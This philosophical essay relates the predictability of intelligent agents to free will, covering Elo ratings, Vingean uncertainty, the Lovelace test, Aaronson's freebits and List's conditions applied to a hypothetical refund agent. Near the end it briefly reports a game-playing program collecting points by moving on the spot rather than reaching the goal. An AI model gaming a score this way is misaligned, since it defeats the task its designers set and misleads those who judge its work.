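If a spectator can narrow the choice to six moves and no further, log₂ 6 or about 2.6 bits of uncertainty remain at each turn. He has one chance in six of naming the next move, and about one in 10³¹ of naming forty in a row. But he can forecast the result with much more confidence if he knows the players' ratings. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player whose opponent's rating is D points higher than hers has an expected score of

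E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points this gives 1/11, or about 0.09. She can expect about nine points from a hundred games, whether they come from nine wins or eighteen draws.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Uncertainty about the winner, if no game is drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.44 bits |
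| 800 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects his forecast of how the game will end, but not his forecast of the next move.

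He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger does not know which way his friend will turn at each junction, but he is sure that they will reach the airport, and he would be equally sure if they had set out from a different house.

The entry *Vingean uncertainty*, on the forum LessWrong, names this state of knowledge after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a superhuman intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The same limit applied to the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves in advance, though they did know that it would try to win.

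*Vingean uncertainty* contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, its human opponent assigns a probability to every possible move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose every turn offers one move that looks to her like a blunder, and she gives it a one in ten chance of being played. If Deep Blue plays it, she should suspect that the move is better than she thought, because the machine chose it over all the others after a long search. If RandomBlue plays it, the lottery has landed on a bad move, which will happen about four times in forty turns. An opponent with unlimited computing power would find no difference between the machines, because that opponent could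 work out Deep Blue's moves with certainty, and a lottery using those probabilities would make the same moves.

A comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a hundred tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 per cent of the time. The comment is right that this combination alone is not a sign of intelligence. But the forecast for the coins follows from the probabilities of the single tosses, whereas Deep Blue's opponent would expect to win if she relied on her probabilities for its single moves.

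Coin tosses also do not correct for disturbances. If somebody turns ten tails over to heads halfway through, later tosses will not make up for it, but a driver who meets a closed road finds another way to the airport. Even a very simple goal can support this kind of forecast. A thermostat also corrects disturbances, so its owner can predict the room's temperature all winter without knowing when the heating will come on.

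### Smarter systems and uncertain goals

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. He offered a proof by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

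The argument is plausible for someone who predicts *every* decision unaided and in time to act on it, but it does not cover someone who predicts only some decisions. Even a beginner can predict a chess machine's next move when its only winning move is checkmate. The argument also does not cover someone who runs a copy of the program, as Turing could with his program on the Manchester computer, because using the copy makes her no smarter. Some tasks also leave no room for superior play, and *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, such as a game whose best strategy people already know.

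Yampolskiy accepted that forecasts can beat chance, and cited Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that even irreducible systems can be predictable in outline. The journal version of his paper has a narrower subtitle, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between her and the system. That may be true of moves, but the ratings show that results become less surprising as the gap between two players widens.

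Yampolskiy concluded that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, although people can make it safer. Unforeseen actions alone don't establish this. Programmers may be baffled by every move their chess program makes and still ensure that it never makes an illegal one, by writing a check that rejects illegal moves. His better argument was that any goal can be reached by infinitely many routes, most of which have bad side effects. The chess example doesn't show this problem because no route to checkmate hurts anybody. A passenger can be certain that her friend will get her to the airport and still have reason to worry if the friend might drive along the pavement.

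Even the forecast that they will arrive depends on several conditions. Yudkowsky had to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route, and knew the city well enough. Suppose that a chess player is rated 800 points above a child, and a spectator thinks there is one chance in five that he is letting her win. If she is sure to win when he does, her expected score is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.21,

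instead of 0.01. With a gap of 400 points it would be 0.27. Doubling the player's advantage hardly helps the spectator, because nearly all of his uncertainty is about what the player wants.

Even an accurate rating can leave a player's competence in a particular position in doubt. The blog apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a story in which a character describes a rating gap as a summary of many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player, weighted by how often each kind of position comes up. The lower-rated player may be the stronger of the two in an unusual endgame that only she has studied.

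A forecaster who knows nothing else about a person can start from what Dennett called the most basic desires, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, but she has no such list for an unfamiliar machine. Yampolskiy pointed out that people may not know a real system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in terms as vague as "make the world better". *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could still guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. But that guess would not help them decide whether to switch the machine on.

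### The Lovelace test

Some writers have looked for signs of mind in machines whose behavior people cannot explain. Ada Lovelace objected that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and Turing answered that machines often took him by surprise. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed a test that required more than surprise. They wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because they thought it encouraged programmers to use tricks. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it produces something by a repeatable process, rather than through a hardware fault, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

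In *Machines with Minds?*, Robert Marks defends the test. He says that although programs sometimes surprise him too, their answers always result from their programming. But everything a computer does results from its program, inputs and state. If pointing this out counts as an explanation, no computer can ever pass, and the test only checks whether something is a computer.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014), reports a similar criticism, that anyone with the resources to build a machine can explain its output, given enough time. This includes machines that learn, because their designer can work out which data led to the result. In Riedl's own version of the test, the designer may fully understand how the machine produced its output. A judge asks for a certain kind of work and sets conditions, for example a story in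 which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge adds one condition at a time until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of conditions it meets across many judges.

"Explain" could also mean, more strictly, saying why the machine produced this output and not another, in terms a person can follow. Many machines would then pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which Turing wanted to allow for machines that work although their engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because the engineers used a largely experimental method. Language models fit this description well. Their engineers can list every multiplication behind a word and still be unable to say why the model produced it. But on this reading, whether a machine has a mind depends on the progress of research. A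 machine would stop having one when somebody published a good explanation, although nothing inside it had changed.

People's behavior is usually easier to explain because they have minds. If a guest leaves in the middle of dinner without a word, the others are baffled until they hear that her babysitter had called. A belief and a wish explain why she left. If no one, including the guest herself, could ever find a reason, the others would be more likely to wonder whether she was ill than to think she had a richer mind.

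Dennett's criterion is almost the opposite of the Lovelace test. He held that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. One difficulty for this view is Blockhead, a creature imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. It looks and acts like a person but takes each response from a gigantic table prepared in advance. The intentional stance would work as well on Blockhead as on a person, yet Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

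If Block is right, it matters how behaviour comes about, as Bringsjord and colleagues also believed. But Blockhead seems mindless because it works nothing out when it responds. If its designer forgot how she had made the table, she could no longer explain its responses, but Blockhead would be no more intelligent than before.

A defender of the Lovelace test could say that an explanation should count against a machine only if it traces the output to the designer's own instructions. The machine could then have reasons, as long as they were its own. This is closer to what Lovelace meant by originating something, and it no longer requires that the designer be unable to explain the output. Similarly, a mother may understand exactly why her son gave away his coat, including how she brought him up, and still regard the gift as his.

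Unforeseen, unexplained and inexplicable outputs are different things. Deep Blue's programmers did not foresee its moves, but they could afterwards trace the search that led to any one of them. If a designer examines an output and cannot account for it, the output is unexplained, but a colleague may explain it next year. To show that it was *inexplicable*, she would have to rule out every possible explanation. She could not do this for a fully determined machine, because its earlier state and inputs account for each step, even if no one can follow them all. An undetermined event, such as the decay of americium in a smoke alarm, is a better candidate for being inexplicable, but it is not evidence that the alarm has a mind.

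## Whether physical chance adds freedom

The libertarian idea that free will needs undetermined events is ancient. Epicurus, who was born in 341 BC, suggested that atoms sometimes swerve from their expected paths and that this leaves room for free will.

The modern case starts from what it means to have a choice. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, pictures time as a road with forks in it. Jane is deciding whether to tell all or to go on living a life of deception, and she has free will on this occasion if she is able to take either fork. The philosopher had argued much earlier, as van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, that nobody has this ability if determinism is true. His reasoning became known as the consequence argument. Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, sets it out in four steps:

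1. If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago settles what we choose today.
2. We cannot alter the state of the universe 100 million years ago.
3. So if determinism is true, we cannot alter what we choose today.
4. So if determinism is true, we don't have free will.

Compatibilists deny that step 3 or step 4 follows. Libertarians accept the reasoning but hold that people have free will, so they conclude that determinism is false.

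Libertarians then face an objection to indeterminism. Van Inwagen called it the *Mind* argument, after the philosophical journal that often published versions of it, and others call it the luck objection. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes his summary that if an act happens by chance, the person who supposedly does it has no control over it, so she cannot have done it freely. Free-will sceptics can accept both arguments. Van Inwagen still believed in free will, but admitted that he found it a mystery.

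### Alice and the thousand replays

Van Inwagen illustrated the luck objection with a story in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, a thousand times in all. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the figures. After a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, counting the original run. After a thousand, the totals are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thought that anyone watching the proportions settle down would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. He concluded that the original outcome was a matter of chance too, because the original run did not differ from the replays in any way that matters.

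In 1884, William James had imagined rewinding the universe for the opposite purpose, to argue that chance of this kind is nothing to fear. He pictured himself walking home from a lecture along Divinity Avenue, then going back ten minutes and taking Oxford Street. Neither walk, he argued, would seem less reasonable than the other. But James imagined only one replay, and it takes many to show how often each choice occurs.

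The proportions don't have to be close to half. If Alice tells the truth in 70 per cent of the replays, her honesty contributes to that figure, since a more devious person might have told the truth in only 20 per cent. But she was equally honest, and had the same reasons, in the 30 per cent of replays in which she lied. Her character and reasons therefore can't explain why she told the truth in *this* replay and lied in another.

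A programmer can rewind a program that has a random source, though nobody can rewind Alice. Such a program might weigh the considerations on each side of a question and assign a weight of 0.7 to "yes". It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers yes if the number is below 0.7. If the programmer saves the program's state just before the draw and restores it a thousand times, with a new draw each time, she will almost certainly count between 650 and 750 yeses. The program's weighing sets the chance of a yes, and the draw determines the answer on each run. With everything else about the program the same, a draw of 0.64 gives a yes and a draw of 0.81 gives a no.

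Shabo's Assimilation Argument, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, is that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they count as free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as free. A libertarian will reply that Alice made a decision, whereas the program's output was random. To answer Shabo, the libertarian would have to say what Alice's deciding adds that could explain why one run differs from the next.

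The story also assumes that the proportions settle. In *The replay argument against agential control*, Pruss (2022) lists three possible outcomes: the proportion settles strictly between 0 and 1, Alice does the same thing in every replay, or the proportion keeps drifting however long God continues. If it kept drifting, nobody could assign a probability to her telling the truth, and the comparison with a lottery would fail. Even then, we would not know what she contributed to any single run.

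### Kane's self-forming choices

The philosopher Robert Kane gave the best-known libertarian reply. He accepted that most of what people do follows from the character they already have, and held that only a few choices need to be undetermined. In these choices, which he called self-forming actions, a person is torn and her decision shapes her later character. Aaronson adds that they may be common in childhood and early adulthood and become rarer as people get set in their ways.

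In Kane's main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels morally bound to stop and help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane held that she is making two efforts at once, one to resist the temptation to walk on and one to ignore her conscience. On his account, the conflict unsettles the activity in her brain enough to magnify tiny undetermined events among her neurons, which leaves it open which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

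Kane compared chance here to an obstacle. If a man brings his arm down on a glass table to break it, whether the glass breaks may be undetermined. If it does break, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it.

The comparison only partly fits, because the man at the table has one aim, while the businesswoman has two that conflict. One of her efforts is bound to fail, and chance settles which. If God replays her choice a thousand times and she helps in 700 runs, her efforts were the same in the other 300. Kane could answer that she is responsible for what she does in each run and doesn't have to be responsible for the difference between runs. That would show that chance need not destroy responsibility, but not that it adds any. A compatibilist would hold her responsible even if her choice had been determined, for the same reason: she acted on her own motives.

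### Chance before the decision

Other philosophers have placed the chance before the person decides. James suggested in 1880 that new ideas come up as accidental variations in the brain, and that experience keeps some and discards the rest, as natural selection does with animals. In 1978 Dennett described a decision-maker in whom a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind. She then reasons about them, and her reasoning determines the decision. Alfred Mele developed a similar model in the 1990s.

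Suppose that a woman has an offer of a job abroad. In 70 per cent of replays she happens to remember how much her father relies on her, and she turns the job down. In the other 30 per cent it doesn't occur to her in time, and she accepts. If God rewinds to a moment before these thoughts, the uncertainty about her decision is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

If we replay a person's decision only from the moment when she has all her considerations in view, she decides the same way every time. Chance doesn't affect how her reasons lead to her action, which answers the objection that an undetermined decision is out of her control.

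However, luck still enters at an earlier point. She did not choose whether to think of her father, and given what she thought of, only one decision was possible. This won't satisfy a libertarian who wants more than one decision to be possible at the moment of deciding. A defender may say that she can think longer, or train herself to be more careful next time, but whether it occurs to her to do so depends on earlier thoughts that also came by chance or by necessity.

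Dennett, a compatibilist, offered the model to libertarians but did not believe that free will requires it. Programs already work this way when they generate candidate solutions at random and keep those that score best, usually using pseudo-random numbers. A truly undetermined generator would not obviously improve their searches.

### Putting a quantum source in a machine

A programmer could test what a quantum source changes by rewinding the yes-or-no program again. If the program draws from a pseudo-random generator and she restores its full state, including the seed, she gets the same answer every time in 1,000 runs. If she replaces the generator with a device that measures quantum events, she gets about 700 yeses and 300 noes, even if she restores the state perfectly each time. The program is now undetermined, so it meets the libertarian's demand for more than one possible next state.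 Its reasons, its weight of 0.7 and the pattern of answers users see are the same as before.

Physicists have good evidence against most hidden rules that the device might also follow, which Aaronson explains with a game for two players who can't communicate. A referee gives each player a random bit, 0 or 1, and each replies with a bit. If both receive a 1, they win if their replies differ. Otherwise, they win if their replies match. Players who agree on a plan in advance can win at most 75 per cent of the time, for example by always replying 0. Players who each measure one of a pair of entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time. If the particles carried fixed answers to every possible measurement, the players could have written those answers into a plan, and the 75 per cent limit would apply.

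Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed the quantum prediction with increasing certainty. Suppes was right that no data could rule out determinism altogether, but a determinist now has to assume something hard to accept, such as that the particles influence each other faster than light, or that a vast hidden arrangement links them to the experimenters' choices of what to measure.

Aaronson doubts that freedom depends on whether a mind's randomness comes from physical chance. He imagines an intelligent robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei, and asks whether it would lose its free will if somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudo-random simulation of them. He thinks that if we credit the robot with free will before the swap, we should do so afterwards. A libertarian can reply that the robot never had free will, because a random source isn't enough for it. But she then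 has to say what else free will requires, and indeterminism can't be the answer, because the robot had that before the swap.

Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, are more hopeful, though they agree that chance alone is not agency. Hartmut Neven works at Google Quantum AI, which builds quantum processors. In their example, a child who loves vanilla ice cream and always picks it may be acting freely, even though anyone can predict her choice. If a die roll decides the flavour instead, her dessert becomes unpredictable, but she no longer has any choice.

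They then propose that a force in physics could be the outward sign of a preference. A strong and consistent preference would show up as deterministic behaviour, and a weaker one as probabilistic behaviour. They argue that machines could have room for preferences because quantum processors are so hard to simulate. With about 100 qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) and 1,000 operations, they say, no computer could calculate the probabilities of the results, and there would be too many different results to estimate the probabilities by tallying them. Nobody could then check whether the processor was following the probabilities of textbook physics or slightly favouring states it preferred.

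Neven and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that agency exists. They call the uncertainty Knightian, meaning that it can't be assigned probabilities, but in standard quantum mechanics each result has an exact probability, even if nobody can compute it in practice. Nobody could work out Turing's program on the Manchester computer from its replies either, and this gave nobody a reason to credit it with preferences. The proposal leaves room for agency, but no experiment on such a processor could confirm it.

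### Aaronson's freebits

Aaronson looks for a limit on what any outsider could *learn* about a person, rather than a limit on computing power such as Lloyd's, which somebody with a slightly bigger computer could get round. He does not claim to explain free will. He says a system has "Knightian freedom" if no outside observer could give accurate probabilities for what it will do, and he regards this as necessary but not sufficient for free will.

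He thinks ordinary probability is not enough because it would make a person like a radioactive nucleus. Physicists know a nucleus's odds of decaying, and they can predict almost perfectly what fraction of a large number of nuclei will have decayed by a certain time. Knightian uncertainty is different in a way programmers know from their work. A programmer can calculate how rarely a program will fail if a bug appears only when a random-number generator returns 3456, but not if it appears only when a user types 3456, because that may be the one number the user cares about.

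Some statisticians reply that a person's willingness to bet always reveals a probability, so Knightian uncertainty is just unfinished analysis. Aaronson answers that rational people can start from different probabilities, and no theorem determines which are right.

Physics offers one place where such uncertainty might be permanent, the exact quantum state in which the universe began. What keeps a predictor from simply measuring whatever remains of that state is the *no-cloning theorem*, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A qubit has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities that a measurement will give 0 or 1. Suppose that a device copies any qubit onto a blank one that starts as |0⟩. It must turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩, and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum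 mechanics is linear, which means that the device treats each part of a combination separately, so from α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it produces

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions can agree only if α or β is zero. A device can therefore copy a plain 0 or 1 but not an arbitrary qubit. Measuring the qubit doesn't help, because this gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

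Aaronson defines a *freebit* as a qubit whose state nobody could learn, even as a set of probabilities, by measuring it or anything else in the universe. If a beam of light has a slowly changing polarisation that nobody can explain, but the light comes from a laser in the next room, a predictor can examine the laser without disturbing the light. A freebit must have no such measurable cause anywhere in its history, back to the beginning of the universe, so few qubits could qualify. One candidate is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Aaronson sees two problems with it. The hot early universe that emitted the radiation may itself have been a measurable cause, and a person in a deep mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably have no freedom while she was there.

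A freebit could affect a decision only if its effects grew large in the brain. In Aaronson's example, an electron absorbs a photon, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens and the neuron fires, causing others to fire. Weather also amplifies small disturbances, but he expects that one more butterfly would hardly change a 23 per cent chance of a storm, because that figure already averages over millions of other disturbances. A neuron close to its firing threshold might be more sensitive. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knew how much of the randomness in neurons came from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat and motion.

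Several findings would refute the proposal:

- Psychologists learn to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets.
- Physicists find a simple description of the universe's first quantum state that settles the probabilities of what people will do.
- Quantum events take too long to affect what a brain does. Aaronson would accept ten seconds but not a year.
- The same events always leave other traces, which a predictor could read without touching the brain.
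- Every quantum state that could tip a decision turns out to have a readable cause.

Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture himself. Its oddest part is his answer to the consequence argument, in which he denies the second step, that the distant past is entirely beyond our power. Whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone is settled, but many microscopic pasts fit the same settled facts, and he suggests that a choice made today might help select which of them was real.

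To answer van Inwagen, Aaronson has to hold that the freebits had no fixed state until Alice chose. If they had one, God would restore it with every other quantum state when he rewinds the universe. Quantum mechanics would then give Alice a definite probability of telling the truth, the share of replays in which she does so would settle near that probability, and the luck objection would apply as before. Freebits would hide the probability from outside predictors, but that would not answer the objection.

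Aaronson considers another objection the most serious of those aimed directly at freebits. A computer that converses as well as a person breaks ties between equally good options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room, which we can suppose are subject to Knightian uncertainty. The computer then seems to have Knightian freedom, and to lose it when somebody disconnects the gerbil. Aaronson replies that anyone can remove the gerbil without changing the program, whereas a brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking. This would explain why nobody could copy the brain, but not what the noise contributes to a decision. If an engineer wired in the gerbil's sensors so thoroughly that removing them would wreck the computer, the tie-breaks would be no more the computer's own than before.

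### Minds that can be copied and rerun

Brains and programs differ more clearly in who can predict them. An engineer can read a digital computer's entire memory without disturbing it, so she can predict a deterministic program by running a copy, as Turing could with his own program. If the program uses a quantum random source, she can still estimate the probability of each output as accurately as she likes by running the copy repeatedly. Aaronson therefore counts such a computer as mechanistic, like a thermostat or a radioactive nucleus.

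Whether a brain belongs in that class depends on how much detail a copy needs. Aaronson's 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* describes two possibilities. Neurons and synapses may form a clean digital layer, with everything beneath it irrelevant noise. If so, a good enough scanner could copy a person, and the no-cloning theorem would not prevent it. Or a faithful copy may have to reproduce the brain down to its molecules, in which case the theorem would forbid it. Nobody knows which is true, so this difference between human beings and programs rests on a conjecture about brains.

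Aaronson has a further reason to care whether a faithful copy of a person needs her exact quantum state. No test could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone from a second copy of her, since both would respond to every situation as she does. If a radio signal could carry enough information to build such a copy, a traveller could go to Mars by having a machine there build one. She would then have to ask what should happen to the original on Earth and which of the two she would wake up as. This difficulty disappears if the copy needs her exact quantum state, because the procedure for transferring a quantum state to a distant place always destroys the original. Aaronson notes that the puzzles don't show copying to be impossible, because something can be physically possible even if it creates problems for philosophers.

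In the 2024 talk, Aaronson applied the same thought to art. He never wanted to frame an AI's picture or poem, however good, because he could refresh and get a thousand others that were equally good on average, whereas a person makes one definite choice and cannot go back. He conceded that this was unfair to the machines, since people would judge an AI's work differently if they agreed not to look at the alternatives. The unfairness suggests that he is describing how people use these programs. If somebody ran a program once, kept the poem and erased the program, the poem would be as unrepeatable as one written by a person, but the program would have been no freer when it wrote it.

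In a comment below the talk, he said that a machine intelligence might have the value he had in mind if it ran on noisy analogue hardware, as brains seem to. A digital AI fed by a "quantum-scale lava lamp" would not, because the same intelligence would remain after somebody disconnected the lamp. He had earlier applied this reasoning to simulated people, arguing that deleting one of several copies would be like damaging property, but deleting the last would be like murder, because nobody could replace it.

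Many people answer that correctly predicting a choice does not make it less free. Aaronson reports that some would call their actions free even if a computer in the next room had predicted all of them days in advance, as long as they had made the choices themselves. The examples of the child who loves vanilla and of Lloyd, whose wife always knew what he would order, support this view. Aaronson accepts that free will could exist in a world of mechanical laws, but not if a machine actually predicted everything a person did and let her check its predictions afterwards. He thinks that opening sealed envelopes and finding every decision correctly predicted would change how she saw herself as radically as hearing the predictions in advance.

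It probably would. But the envelopes would show only that someone else knew her reasons and could follow them to the same conclusion, not that she chose for other reasons or would have made the same choice if her reasons had been different. If a duplicate of the child also picks vanilla, the child is no longer unique, but she still gets vanilla because she wanted it.

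## What each account of free will asks of a machine

Compatibilists would agree that the child who picks vanilla chooses freely, but they disagree about what a choice needs to be free. Healthy adults usually meet all of these conditions, so the disagreement seldom affects how people judge one another, but a machine may meet some and fail others.

The machines most in dispute are *language-model agents*, programs that let a language model act as well as write. The program gives the model a task and carries out the action specified in the model's reply, such as searching a database or sending an email. It then adds the result to the text the model reads and runs the model again, repeating this until a reply indicates that the task is finished. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up her order, reads the shop's rules,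 and either refunds her money or refuses.

### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt began with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Roughly, her will is free when she can act on the desire she wants to act on.

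Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but the craving always wins. The other has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton and thought the question of free will does not arise for him. Anyone who knows the two men can predict that both will take the drug, so the prediction doesn't reveal the difference Frankfurt cared about.

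The refund agent seems to have two aims that can conflict, pleasing customers and following the shop's rules. If asked, it may say that it would rather be fair than popular. But it learned to write from people who say such things, and companies train their models to describe themselves in particular ways, so its answer is poor evidence of a second-order volition. The evidence would be better if the preference decided which aim the agent followed when nobody had asked about it. Even that would not be conclusive, because it is easy to build one control that governs another, such as a timer that lowers a thermostat's target temperature at night. Frankfurt would presumably answer that a thermostat has no desires for a second-order desire to be about, which leaves open what it takes for a program to want anything.

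Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action without having been able to do otherwise. His example can be adapted to a software agent that decides refunds for a shop. The shop installs a monitor that will switch the agent's decision to "pay" if the agent is about to refuse a customer with a broken lamp. The agent decides to pay because the customer's photograph shows the pieces, so the monitor does nothing. The agent could not have refused, yet it paid for the same reason as it would have without the monitor. Some libertarians object to the human version because a monitor could not reliably predict an undetermined choice from any earlier sign. This objection does not apply to a deterministic program, because the monitor can predict the program's decision by running a copy with the same input.

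### Fischer and Ravizza on reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action if the process that leads to it, which they call its mechanism, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To be moderately responsive, the mechanism must enable her to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an outsider can understand. There must also be at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do something else and the same mechanism leads her to do it for that reason. A determined mechanism can satisfy both requirements, because they concern what it would do in other situations.

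The shop could test its agent by changing the customers' emails. Suppose three customers send equally good evidence, and the agent pays the one who asks for £50 but refuses the ones who ask for £20 and £100. No outsider could make sense of this, so the agent would fail the first requirement. An agent that consistently followed the evidence would pass, and anyone who knew the evidence could predict its decisions.

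Ownership is harder for a machine to achieve. Fischer and Ravizza think a person makes the mechanism behind her actions her own by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and who can fairly be praised and blamed. Children learn this from how others react to them. An agent that starts afresh with each customer can't learn it that way. Engineers can give it a memory, but it is unclear what it would have to remember to form a view of itself.

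In *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Ville Kokko (2025) applies a looser idea of responsiveness to AI. On this account, an agent is more responsive the better it takes account of all its reasons together. This explains why a compulsion restricts freedom but a firm conviction doesn't. A compulsion determines what the agent does even when the agent's other reasons outweigh it, whereas a conviction does so because of its importance among them.

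Kokko describes a program that learns to play a computer game and collects points by moving repetitively on the spot instead of trying to reach the goal. He calls it a partial agent because it has nothing to weigh against the score. He contrasts it with an agent trying to reach a flag in a field. That agent may have to go round a wall or get through a locked door, and a human who found somebody badly injured on the way would almost always stop to help. Nobody can write all of this down as fixed rules. Kokko therefore suggests that a machine able to pursue its goals in the real world might need to weigh several goals flexibly, and that this might make it easier to align with what people want. He admits that such a machine could still deliberately act against people.

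### List's three conditions

The fullest application of an account of free will to AI comes from the philosopher Christian List. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should not look for a mysterious property, undetermined algorithms or unpredictable behaviour. We should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as meeting three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
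- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

The first condition builds on Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. List also allows a stricter reading, on which a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

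List counts as a belief any state that represents how things are, and as a desire any state that represents a target or ranks the possibilities. Critics object that a language model may be only a "stochastic parrot", which produces words that statistically fit the prompt but has no stable beliefs. It would support their view if an agent told one customer she had thirty days to return a lamp and told another he had sixty. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that beliefs could help a model predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found states inside language models that encode places and times and persist when the prompt is reworded.

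On this view, experiments could show whether the refund agent has beliefs. Suppose one internal state leads the agent to pay the customer, order a new lamp and report the courier, and the agent does none of these things when an engineer removes that state. We could then reasonably call the state a belief that the lamp arrived broken.

### One determined program, two possible futures

List argues that a deterministic program can meet the second condition, even though its full state allows only one next step, because "possible" means different things at different levels of description. We can ask what can happen given every binary operation in the machine (the micro-level) or given only its beliefs, goals and choices (the macro-level).

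A program with four micro-states is enough to show the difference. In states 1 and 2, the refund agent is weighing the woman's request with the same beliefs and goals, and only a digit in its pseudo-random generator differs. It intends to pay in state 3 and to refuse in state 4.

| Micro-state | Macro-state | Next micro-state | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighing the request | 3 | Intends to pay |
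| 2 | Weighing the request | 4 | Intends to refuse |
| 3 | Intends to pay | 3 | Intends to pay |
| 4 | Intends to refuse | 4 | Intends to refuse |

If f is the rule that takes each micro-state to the next, then f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4, and the program is determined. But the macro-state "weighing the request" is the set W = {1, 2}, and

f(W) = {f(1), f(2)} = {3, 4}.

Given only that the agent is weighing the request, it may form either intention. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely, someone who knows only the macro-state has one bit of uncertainty about which intention it will form, while someone who knows the micro-state has none. A macro-level description is deterministic only when all the micro-states in each group lead to the same next group. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such groupings in cellular automata. List's account requires groupings in which some micro-states in the same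 group lead to different next groups.

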